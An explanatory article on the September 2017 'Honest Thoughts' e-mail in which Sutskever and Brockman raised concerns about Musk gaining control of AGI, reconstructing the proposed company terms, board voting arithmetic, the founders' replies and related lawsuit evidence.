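# The September 2017 "Honest Thoughts" E-mail from Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman to Elon Musk and Sam Altman

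## The deal under negotiation in September 2017

On the afternoon of 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI, sent an e-mail titled "Honest Thoughts" to his fellow founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He wrote for himself and a fourth founder, Greg Brockman. The four had spent about six weeks negotiating a new company that would carry on OpenAI's work and raise far more money than donors seemed likely to give. Sutskever and Brockman warned that the company could leave Musk in sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They also asked Altman what he really wanted. Nine minutes later Musk called off the talks. The four never launched the company together, and in 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft over the for-profit business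 that OpenAI later built without him. The e-mail became an exhibit at the trial in Oakland, California, in 2026.

Sutskever did not state the deal's terms in the e-mail, since everyone reading it had been arguing about them for weeks. The terms have to be reconstructed from other messages and notes from that summer, most of which became public through the lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) released a large batch in a blog post meant to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI selected the messages as a party to the lawsuit, but the post reproduces many of them at length, with their dates.

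### The founders and the nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity with no shareholders, funded by donations. The judge in the later lawsuit listed the undisputed facts in a ruling published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, and they set up an organisation whose technology would benefit the public and that would not exist for anyone's private gain. Musk and Altman became its co-chairs.

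Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was among OpenAI's largest donors. He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid for the office. OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims against him that, before the launch, he had insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He eventually donated about $38 million in total.

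Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises young companies. Brockman was a software engineer who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, the group's scientist, had helped build AlexNet as a graduate student, an image-recognition program that persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks, and had then worked at Google. By 2017 he and Brockman were sending Musk regular reports on the laboratory's research, partly to make his visits more useful. Between visits, much of their communication went through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk as his liaison with OpenAI and later joined its board.

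All four men were worried about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis had co-founded and that Google owned. When Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever met over dinner in July 2015 to explore the project, they discussed whether a new laboratory could ever compete with it. They also feared that if AGI was as powerful as they expected, whoever controlled the first one might end up with power over everybody else. In an early e-mail, Musk suggested the name "Freemind" to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes that e-mail among the trial exhibits, along with a December 2016 message from Musk to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company. In it he said that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up with DeepMind, and that making it a nonprofit might have been a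 mistake because people felt less urgency. Musk therefore had doubts about the nonprofit at least nine months before the September 2017 e-mail.

### Why the founders wanted more money

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an e-mail titled "The business of building AGI", which argued that the speed of computers limited what AI researchers could discover. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment ran longer, researchers lost track of what they were testing, and if it finished sooner, they trained a bigger model. Faster hardware would therefore make larger experiments practical, and he thought the right algorithms would follow.

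Until shortly before, nobody had been able to speed up a single experiment by running it on many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks). A big company could run more experiments than a university, but not faster ones. But Facebook had just trained an image classifier on 256 GPUs at close to 256 times the speed of one, so the advantage was passing to whoever owned the most chips. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000.

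He asked for 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the following year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, although he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to reach AGI in the end. Set against the nonprofit's income, these are awkward numbers. The first year's hardware alone would have used up most of the $20 million a year that Musk was giving, and at that rate $10 billion would have taken five centuries. (In its 2025 filing OpenAI put the expected computing costs at billions of dollars annually. Sutskever's figure in July 2017 was for hardware in total.)

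Sutskever also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and he wanted OpenAI to have exclusive access to the design of Cerebras, a start-up making chips specifically for neural networks. He thought this design was far ahead of Google's own AI chips, provided that Cerebras could deliver it. The next day Brockman and Musk discussed some form of merger with Cerebras and then, as a separate matter, OpenAI's legal structure. Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk.

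A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date.

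A win at the video game Dota 2 turned this into a negotiation. Dota 2 is a fantasy battle game, normally played by two teams of five, and professionals compete at it for large prizes. OpenAI had trained a program to play a simplified one-against-one version. The program learned by playing against itself and kept improving as the team gave it more computing power, which made it a small demonstration of Sutskever's argument. On 11 August 2017, it beat one of the best human players. That night Musk wrote to the other three: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He wanted to talk the following afternoon.

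### The terms

The founders called the company they had in mind a "B-corp", their loose name for a public benefit corporation. Such a company can have shareholders and pay them profits, but it also has a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a September call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wanted to get from the nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was still a company, without losing the moral high ground. Sutskever had considered keeping the nonprofit and putting an ordinary corporation beside it, but he preferred a new entity bound to the mission from the start, because an ordinary corporation would have no obligation to the mission. Musk agreed and said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". Nobody in the published notes specifies what form, or whether the nonprofit would have any power over the company.

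Musk's funding had meanwhile stopped. In late August, Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly $5 million and asked whether to continue withholding it, and Musk said yes.

**Equity.** Musk was to own more than half of the company. In text messages between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September, one of them (Zilis, according to OpenAI) described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" per cent. OpenAI later said that Musk had explained on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

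An exhibit from the same month gives a more exact division. Birchall sent Musk what he called a "more user friendly version" of an ownership table that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. According to The Verge, the table gave Musk 51.20 per cent, more than four and a half times the 11.01 per cent it gave each of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. That left just under 16 per cent, and the table also listed shares for employees by name. It is unclear whether everyone had agreed to this division. In another September e-mail, Brockman sent Musk a proposed table and details of how much each founder could invest. Musk answered: "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this."

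Brockman and Zilis understood the proposal, as it stood on 4 September, to give the board all the power and guarantee Musk three seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more. Owning most of the shares would therefore not by itself have decided who ran the company. Brockman and Zilis did not know whether or when the company would change to a more conventional board.

Sutskever then suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, which would have split the first board evenly. Musk replied at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September, copying Brockman but not Altman. He accepted the three seats for the others. Common stockholders would elect those three directors, and Musk expected the three founders to keep the seats unless they left or lost the confidence of a huge share of those stockholders. He wanted four seats for himself. The investors in the first funding round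 would have the right to appoint those four directors, and Musk would be by far the largest of these investors. He did not expect to fill the seats immediately, but he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

It would change because the board would grow. Musk's rough target was 12 directors, or more likely 16 if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Each new lead investor or ally would probably bring one director, and the board would also have independent members. Musk wanted all of them to understand technology deeply, know at least the basics of AI and have strong morals. If he filled all four of his seats, the votes would have divided as follows.

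| Directors | Musk's four seats | The other founders' three seats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | none |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 56% |

With seven directors, Musk's appointees could outvote the other founders. An eighth director would have ended that majority. Musk himself did the calculation for a board of 16. His share of the votes would fall to a quarter, which he called his minimum comfort level, and all four founders together would have seven votes. He wrote that if everyone else the founders had invited onto the board was truly against them, they should probably lose. In his experience, decisions on a board of sensible people rarely came down to a single vote.

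The board could grow from seven to sixteen only if all but one of the existing directors approved each new member. Removing a director required the same level of agreement. On a board of seven, a new director would have needed six votes, so any two directors, such as two of Musk's appointees or two of the other founders, could have blocked the appointment. Musk set no deadline for the board to reach any particular size.

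Musk ended by saying that he had "a really good feeling about this" and asking whether it all seemed reasonable. At the trial, he told jurors that his majority stake was also meant to dilute quickly as more investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In late August, Brockman and Sutskever had raised with Zilis the question of how long Musk's control would last, which became the main subject of the e-mail.

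According to OpenAI, Musk also told the others that he would need to be chief executive. The questions that Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman in the e-mail suggest that he wanted the title too.

On Musk's instructions, Birchall set up the B-corp, a Delaware public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The name followed the pattern of SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corp. The company was registered on 15 September, two days after the board proposal. In its 2025 filing, OpenAI presented this as Musk carrying out his own plan. A text message he sent to Zilis and others that month suggests more cooperation. He wrote that they should get going on the OpenAI B-corp "as I promised Greg and Ilya", and added that there was still no word from Altman.

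On 19 September, Brockman and Sutskever had a non-solicit agreement in front of them and were considering their final commitment to the company, of which the agreement was a part. A non-solicit agreement is a promise not to recruit an organisation's staff after leaving it. This mattered because the laboratory had only a few dozen people and its main asset was the researchers it had hired. A founder who left would have to start again without his colleagues. The exact wording of the September agreement is not public. It is separate from the non-solicit that Musk asked for in October, after the talks had failed, as one of his conditions for continuing with the nonprofit.

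## What the e-mail says and how Musk and Altman replied

Sutskever and Brockman began the e-mail with that final commitment. They wrote that while considering it the day before, they had "realized we'd made a mistake". They had not raised several important concerns about the deal with Musk or Altman because they were afraid of harming the relationship, making the other two think less of them, and losing them as partners.

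Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the copy that became a court document in Musk's lawsuit. The e-mail is about 900 words long and has an opening, a part addressed to Musk, a part addressed to Altman, and a part in which Sutskever and Brockman criticise themselves. At the end, they asked whether all four could meet that day. They did not reject the deal, but they warned that some of their concerns might prove unresolvable. They hoped to work through them and carry on together.

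### The argument about control

The part addressed to Musk starts warmly. Sutskever and Brockman told him that the mission had its best chance if they joined forces with him. They were willing to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves "easily firable", if working with him required it. The warmth was probably sincere. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur early on.

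Then they turned to what they had overlooked. The idea that they would actually build AGI had seemed so hubristic that they had never seriously considered what would follow if they did. Once they considered it, they reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The structure under negotiation gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".
2. Musk said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but during the negotiation he had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job.
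3. His intention to give up control might therefore not last. As the company made real progress towards AGI, he might decide to keep it.
4. The others could not rely on the threat of leaving. Musk had told them that this was their greatest power, but a company on track to AGI would be much more important than any individual.
5. The founders could create some other structure that avoided the danger.

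Sutskever and Brockman concluded that it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also noted that Musk shared their worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". If good intentions were not enough of a safeguard in Hassabis's case, it is hard to see why they would have been in Musk's.

The argument requires only some chance that Musk would change his mind when nobody could stop him, not that he had bad intentions. This matters because the chief executive example is fairly weak evidence. Plenty of people who run companies want their authority to be clear, but few want to rule the world. Still, if the stakes were as high as all four founders believed, even a small chance was worth removing, provided that removing it did not mean giving up too much.

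Sutskever and Brockman did not describe the other structure or explain who would hold power in it, although more depends on this last step of their argument. Their offer to give up their own control and become easy to fire would have left them even less able to restrain Musk, so somebody else, such as Altman or outside directors, would have had to do it.

OpenAI later supplied stronger evidence about Musk's attitude to control. In its 2026 post, it recalled Musk saying that he needed full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past". It also said that he surprised the other founders, during a discussion of succession, by talking about his children controlling AGI. He would have had little reason to plan who would inherit control if he expected to give it up within a few years. However, OpenAI published these recollections more than eight years later, during a lawsuit,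 and did not include notes of either remark in the post.

### Would the board have diluted Musk's control?

Sutskever and Brockman did not mention board seats in the e-mail. The best available check on the first step of their argument is the proposal Musk had sent a week earlier, although the terms may have changed in the meantime. In it, Musk had already addressed the worry about control by proposing to start with four of seven seats and keep four as the board grew to sixteen, which would reduce his share to 25 per cent.

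The table shows how much difference adding directors to the board would have made if Musk's four appointees always voted as one bloc, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever always voted as another, and every additional director was an outsider.

| Directors | Votes for a majority | Outsiders Musk needs | Outsiders the other founders need | Votes to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | none | cannot win | 6 |
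| 8 | 5 | 1 of 1 | cannot win | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 11 |
| 16 | 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 15 |

On a board of sixteen, Musk would have had only a small advantage over the other founders, and they could have outvoted him on anything with the other directors' support. But reaching that size would have been difficult, as the last column shows. Only one director could dissent from an addition, so at least three of Musk's four appointees would have had to agree to every new member, whatever the size of the board.

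Musk could therefore have blocked the board's expansion, which was meant to dilute his control. The other founders had the same veto, but a deadlock would have kept the board at seven, where Musk had the majority. He could not have been outvoted until the board had nine directors, so his own appointees would first have had to approve two outsiders.

Musk's case is helped by the fact that he did not expect to fill his four seats immediately. While those seats were empty, the other three founders would have been the only directors, and any two of them could have approved a fourth director. They could have used this period to enlarge the board if they had agreed on suitable outsiders. But Musk could have ended it by naming his four directors whenever he disliked where things were going.

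Diluting Musk's shares, as he told jurors he had intended, would not have solved the problem either. The right to appoint the four directors belonged to investors in the first funding round, and Musk expected to hold a large majority of that round. Investors in later rounds would not have shared that right. Under the terms of 13 September, Musk could therefore have kept all four seats even if his stake fell well below half of the company's equity.

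The first step of the argument holds up, at least against these terms. Although they did not guarantee Musk permanent control, and he may well have meant to let the board grow, they left that decision largely to him.

The step about leaving is also more convincing when read alongside the board terms. Musk held that his control would shrink as the company grew, but Sutskever and Brockman argued that their own leverage would shrink too. If the two of them had walked out in September 2017, they would have badly damaged a laboratory of a few dozen people. Their departure would have mattered much less to a company with billions of dollars of hardware and a nearly finished AGI. The arrangement was safe only if Musk lost control before they lost their leverage, and Musk could delay his loss of control. The non-solicit agreement would have weakened their leverage immediately.

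### Cerebras and the counterbalance

Sutskever and Brockman then listed two "smaller concerns". One was that if they decided to buy the chip start-up Cerebras, Sutskever had a strong sense that the purchase would go through Tesla. He asked why OpenAI could not make it instead. He argued that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders differed from OpenAI's mission, so OpenAI might not get the best result.

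This seems more significant than Sutskever and Brockman made it sound. Sutskever had told Musk that exclusive access to the Cerebras design would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. If Tesla owned Cerebras, the most valuable hardware in the project would have belonged to a company that Musk already ran, and independent directors at OpenAI could not have changed that. Sutskever and Brockman did not make this argument and discussed only the shareholders. Within months, according to OpenAI's 2025 filing, Musk proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI.

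Sutskever and Brockman's other concern was about Altman's role. They thought the nonprofit had succeeded because both Musk and Altman were in it, with Altman as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They considered themselves much worse at this. They cited the negotiation as evidence, saying they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control "while Sam stood his ground".

This admission matters because the other founders' three board seats would have restrained Musk only if the people in them were willing to vote against him. Two of the three were now telling him that they had not been willing so far.

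It is less clear where Altman had resisted Musk. In the e-mail, Sutskever and Brockman credited him only with resisting Musk over control. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes him telling the jury about a disagreement over equity. Altman thought Musk's proposed split did not reflect the other founders' work, and he "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya". He could have resisted Musk on both points.

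### The questions to Altman

The part addressed to Altman also begins with praise. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that whenever they were stuck, he had an answer that "turned out to be deep and correct", and that he had thought very hard about the way forward. They said they understood technical execution but could not tell how decisions about the company's structure would play out over the next month, year or five years.

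Sutskever and Brockman then told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiation, "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that a system is trained to minimise. Someone who knows it can often predict what the system will do in a new situation, instead of having to guess from its past behaviour. They meant that they did not know what Altman really wanted.

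Sutskever and Brockman's praise of Altman helps explain their concern. They could not judge the structure for themselves, so they had to rely on his advice. But they did not know his aims, which made even good advice hard to use. His answer might be the best one for the mission or the best one for something else he wanted.

Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, how it connected to his "political goals", and how his thinking had changed over time. They did not explain which political goals they meant, presumably because Altman already knew.

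Both Musk and Altman wanted to be chief executive of the company. Sutskever and Brockman treated Musk's interest in the title as a sign that he wanted control, but said they could not explain Altman's. They did not accuse Altman of wanting to be a dictator, or say which, if either, of the two men should have the job. Their objection to Musk was more about the company's structure than about him, so it would also have applied to a company that gave Altman the same power.

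### What the authors admitted about themselves

Sutskever and Brockman had also let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, so they had not pushed on control. They thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?"

They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. The comparison fits quite well, because Sutskever and Brockman had been negotiating as though the company would not achieve what it was set up to do. A founder with a large stake in an ordinary successful start-up could reasonably leave control to somebody else, but control became the central question only if the company achieved that goal.

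Sutskever and Brockman therefore gave more than one explanation for their silence. At the beginning of the e-mail they wrote that they had been afraid to speak. Here they wrote that money had kept them from pressing the point, and in the part addressed to Musk, that they had not thought seriously about success. These explanations can all be true, but they do not fit together perfectly. If the two had not thought seriously about success, they may not yet have noticed the concerns they said they were afraid to raise. Other records from 2017 help show how accurate this account of their motives is.

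They also admitted that they "did not speak our full truth" during the negotiation. They wrote that they had excuses, but that their silence had damaged the process and they might lose both Musk and Altman because of it.

### The replies

Musk answered at 2:17 PM, nine minutes after Sutskever sent the 900-word e-mail. His reply began, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw."

Musk told Sutskever and Brockman either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was just a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. He ended with "Discussions are over."

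Musk did not respond to the argument about control, the point about Cerebras or the request for a meeting. OpenAI argued in its 2025 filing that he was refusing to take part in any for-profit company he could not control. The order of events fits this, since he ended the talks as soon as the others objected to his control. But the reason he gave was the risk that Sutskever and Brockman would live on his donations and then leave. From his side this was a fair worry, because they had just told him that they had not been candid and that they were hesitating over a commitment that included the non-solicit agreement. His reply is consistent with either motive, and he may have had both.

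In August, Musk had already approved withholding his quarterly $5 million, so the threat about money in his reply mainly added a condition to a payment he was already withholding. He still paid the rent on OpenAI's office until 2020, according to Bloomberg Government.

Musk did not define a "firm commitment." In early October, according to OpenAI's 2026 account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk's conditions for supporting the nonprofit were two more board seats for himself, a promise from them not to quit for some period, and a non-solicit agreement. They considered these conditions but never accepted them.

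At 3:08 PM, 51 minutes after his first reply, Musk wrote again to explain that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". He had withdrawn the entire proposed for-profit, including its equity split and board, five days after his staff had registered a company for it. This ruled out reading his first message as pressure on Sutskever and Brockman to drop their objections and sign. They had asked for a different structure, but could now only stay with the existing nonprofit or leave.

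Altman replied at 9:17 the next morning, choosing one of Musk's two options in a single line, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In the thread, he did not answer the questions about his motives, though he may have done so in person. The word "remain" is a little surprising because, according to the notes OpenAI published of the September call, Musk said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up.

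The Verge describes the exchange as a negotiation between two camps, with Musk and Altman on one side and Sutskever and Brockman on the other. This is accurate about who was questioning whom but misleading about control, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Altman had been resisting Musk on that issue when they had not.

### Differences between the published copies

The times above come from the court copy. In the copy OpenAI published in its 2024 post, all three replies are marked 2:17 PM on 20 September. This is very unlikely to be right, because Musk would have had to send a message and clarify it, and Altman to answer, within a single minute. The identical times also make Musk's clarification look like part of his first reaction, and Altman's endorsement of the nonprofit look instant, when he had 19 hours to think about it.

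The copies also differ on the non-solicit agreement. In the court copy, Sutskever and Brockman were considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement". OpenAI's copy has the same words about the commitment, followed by "(even the non-solicit agreement)". In the court wording, the agreement was something they had to take into account when deciding whether to commit, while in OpenAI's it was one of the things they would be committing to, and perhaps a minor one. OpenAI did not explain the difference in its post. The court copy is probably more reliable, given the problem with OpenAI's times, but the times do not prove which wording Sutskever sent.

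A smaller change is in the hope they expressed near the beginning. In the court copy they hoped to work through their concerns "and all continue working together", where "all" means the four founders, but in OpenAI's copy they hoped to "work through them all", where it means the concerns. OpenAI's copy also puts several of the points in bullets. The argument about control is worded the same in both.

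## What other private records from 2017 show

Sutskever and Brockman wrote the e-mail to two men they still hoped to go into business with, so they had reasons to present their own motives carefully. Other records from the same months are less diplomatic. Zilis sent Musk written reports of what the other founders told her, and they did not get copies. Brockman kept a private electronic journal, which included notes of calls and meetings. Both became public through Musk's lawsuit, Zilis's reports as whole e-mails and the journal in excerpts that each side published to help its case.

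### What Musk had already heard about control

In late August 2017, more than three weeks before the e-mail, Brockman asked Zilis to talk through the deal with him, and Sutskever joined them. She wrote up the conversation for Musk as a list of seven unanswered questions and sent it just after midnight on 28 August, copying his aide Sam Teller. She told Musk she was not advocating any of it.

The first two questions were about control. Sutskever and Brockman wondered whether Musk required absolute control at the start, or whether he could be overruled if everyone else disagreed, perhaps through a broader board. Zilis wrote that their one non-negotiable seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would ever control AGI absolutely. Power over the company had to be distributed after the first two or three years, whatever had happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever by then.

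Brockman and Sutskever were fairly relaxed about Musk's control in the early years. They would accept him having more control if he gave the company more of his time, and Zilis guessed that they would agree to "near full control" if he gave it five to ten hours a week. They also wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that, and to set aside more shares for employees.

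Musk answered seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote. He asked Zilis to encourage them to start a company and added, "I've had enough."

So Sutskever and Brockman were not quite right when they wrote in September that they had not raised their concerns. Musk had already read the main one and reacted badly. They may have meant that they had never put it to him themselves, or never explained it. Zilis's memo contained a demand for a contract term. In the e-mail they gave the reason for it, which was much harder to tell him. They did not trust his intention to give up control to last.

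The memo also suggests that they slightly overstated their carelessness. They wrote in the e-mail that they had not seriously considered the implications of success, but in August they had held a firm view about who should control AGI if anyone created it. They seem to have neglected that view afterwards. On 4 September Brockman could still only guess whether Musk meant to include a way for others to overrule him. Musk's proposal of 13 September had neither an ironclad agreement nor a date, yet they were close to committing themselves six days later.

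Brockman's notes of a September call with Musk and Sutskever give the same impression. The call was probably shortly before 15 September, because Musk said he would start on the B-corp the next day, and OpenAI gives the 15th as the date he created it. Musk promised the project would be his top priority in the coming weeks. Sutskever said all that was left was "the minor thing of actually doing it". Nobody in the published extract mentions who would control the company.

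Both sides have also used these notes to argue about whether Musk wanted OpenAI to stay a charity. His lawyers quoted his phrase "essentially philanthropic" endeavour. The judge followed them in her January 2026 order, published by FindLaw, and wrote that Musk had insisted throughout that OpenAI "remain" one. But in the longer extract that OpenAI released that month, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". This clearly supports OpenAI on whether he wanted it to stay a charity. It does not support OpenAI's further claim that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls the company, because in the notes he gave the nonprofit no such power.

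OpenAI's post also suggests that some of the distrust came from reference checks. Musk had asked the other founders to talk to people who had worked closely with him. One of these people said that his Mars ambitions had begun as a philanthropic project and grown into a commercial one, and that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies. This is OpenAI's recollection, published during the lawsuit, and OpenAI does not name the person. If it is accurate, Sutskever and Brockman had heard a warning about good intentions changing as a project grows, which is close to what they wrote in the e-mail.

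Musk's September reply echoed his August one, in which he had also written "I've had enough" and said that Sutskever and Brockman should go off on their own. He carried on negotiating after that, and sixteen days after the memo he wrote that he had a really good feeling about the deal. If Zilis passed on his August reply, it would help to explain why Sutskever and Brockman were afraid to speak, and why they might have expected him to calm down again. The pattern fits OpenAI's view that he walked away when others questioned his control. But the memo also asked for more of his time and a different division of shares, so it is hard to say which item annoyed him.

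### Principle and money

Sutskever and Brockman admitted in the e-mail that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing Musk about control. Brockman's journal is the best check on this because he was not trying to persuade anyone in it. Musk's lawyers obtained it during the lawsuit and picked out the passage that the judge later quoted. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote. He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a gap in the quotation, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things", their ability to choose (although he thought they might be able to overrule Musk) and "the economics".

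The date of the passage is uncertain. The judge put it in September 2017, but Local News Matters, reporting from the trial, placed the line about $1 billion in August. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018, but the year must be a mistake, because Musk had left by then and there were no terms of his to accept. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* also describes an August 2017 entry, probably the same one, in which Brockman weighed money against the mission. 21 August 2017 seems the most likely date, although the line about Musk's terms could come from a later entry.

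Musk's lawyers presented the journal as evidence that Brockman and Altman cared more about enriching themselves than about OpenAI's work, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. On this reading, the e-mail's talk of dictatorship was a pretext for removing a partner who wanted most of the shares. Brockman testified that he had been at "a fork in the road", choosing between giving Musk total control and raising capital as a for-profit, and that $1 billion would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. OpenAI complained in its January 2026 post that Musk was quoting the journal out of context, but it did not discuss the $1 billion line.

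The journal confirms that money mattered to Brockman, but it does not quite match the e-mail, where money was a reason to keep quiet. In the journal, money was also a reason to resist Musk, whose terms threatened both Brockman's freedom and his fortune.

A change in the offer might explain the difference. Zilis thought in August that Brockman and Sutskever would settle for stakes slightly more than a tenth of Musk's, which suggests that they had been offered less. If Musk held 50 to 60 per cent, a tenth of his stake would be worth $1 billion only if the company were worth $17–20 billion. In the September ownership table, each of them had 11.01 per cent, which would reach $1 billion at a company value of about $9 billion. Brockman could well have thought the economics were ruined in August and good enough a few weeks later.

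If so, the timing of the e-mail is a problem for Musk's reading. Sutskever and Brockman sent it when the money on offer had probably improved, and sending it put that money at risk. They also wrote that they would give up equity to keep working with him, though such an offer is easy to make. Musk's reading could still hold if Brockman already expected to do better in a company without Musk, as "get out from Elon" suggests.

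Brockman's journal entry of 6 November, nearly seven weeks after the talks had failed, is better evidence of a sincere worry about control. The first option he listed was a "b-corp w/ appropriate control structure", and he had no need to mention control for Musk's benefit. The phrase might mean a structure that protected the world from a dictator, or simply one that left Brockman and Sutskever in charge, and Brockman may not have distinguished sharply between the two.

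These records are mostly evidence about Brockman. Sutskever sent the e-mail, but no private notes of his from that autumn have become public. In Brockman's notes of a conversation on or shortly before 6 November, Sutskever said that he had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in the nonprofit. Brockman also recorded him as feeling that it would be morally wrong to kick Musk out. There is little sign in these notes that Sutskever was seeking a fortune.

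### Whether they accepted the nonprofit

Two days after the e-mail, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit. She wrote that they knew they would need to guarantee they "won't go off doing something else". Musk replied "Ok".

That evening she reported that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit but had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He had told them he needed to step away for ten days to work out how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. It also bothered him that they had kept the whole staff informed during the negotiation, which he thought was distracting. The two had asked him in the e-mail what he really wanted, but Zilis recorded no answer. Her report is a summary written for Musk, and Altman knew she worked for him.

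The founders also disagreed about whether donations could fund the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He mentioned that a donor called Holden (presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) disliked the for-profit plan and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

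The guarantee never came. According to OpenAI's 2026 post, Brockman and Sutskever hesitated to accept Musk's October conditions because they doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money, and because Musk would remain free to start a competitor. They asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, and she said it might be, but not for six to nine months. A few weeks later Musk began arguing that OpenAI should merge into Tesla. Earlier that year, at Musk's request, OpenAI had sent a team that included Brockman and Sutskever to help with Tesla's self-driving software, and Musk had then hired one of the team, Andrej Karpathy.

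In his entry of 6 November, Brockman noted after breakfast with Sutskever that "we truly want the b-corp". Musk's lawyers quoted this as proof of a secret plan but left out the next two sentences, in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever also wanted to get back to work and that it was "not super clear how we get there". Elsewhere in the entry, he ranked the nonprofit below a B-corp but above Tesla.

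The most disputed lines begin "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". Brockman added that he did not want to say so, and that if they were doing a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge wrote that Brockman's notes could be read to suggest an intention to deceive, though at that stage she had to interpret the evidence in Musk's favour. Read in full, these particular lines suggest the opposite, because Brockman was working out what he could honestly tell Musk. He went on to write what they could say instead, "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". Afterwards he recorded that they had told Musk they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and to raise money there, which was in line with what he had planned to say.

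In another passage, more damaging to him, Brockman wrote that he could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk would "correctly" be able to say they had not been honest with him, because they still hoped for a for-profit, "just without him". A few lines earlier he had written, "the true answer is that we want him out." OpenAI replied that the preference for a B-corp was no secret and that Musk and his staff knew of it. That may be so, but OpenAI does not claim that anyone told Musk they wanted the company without him.

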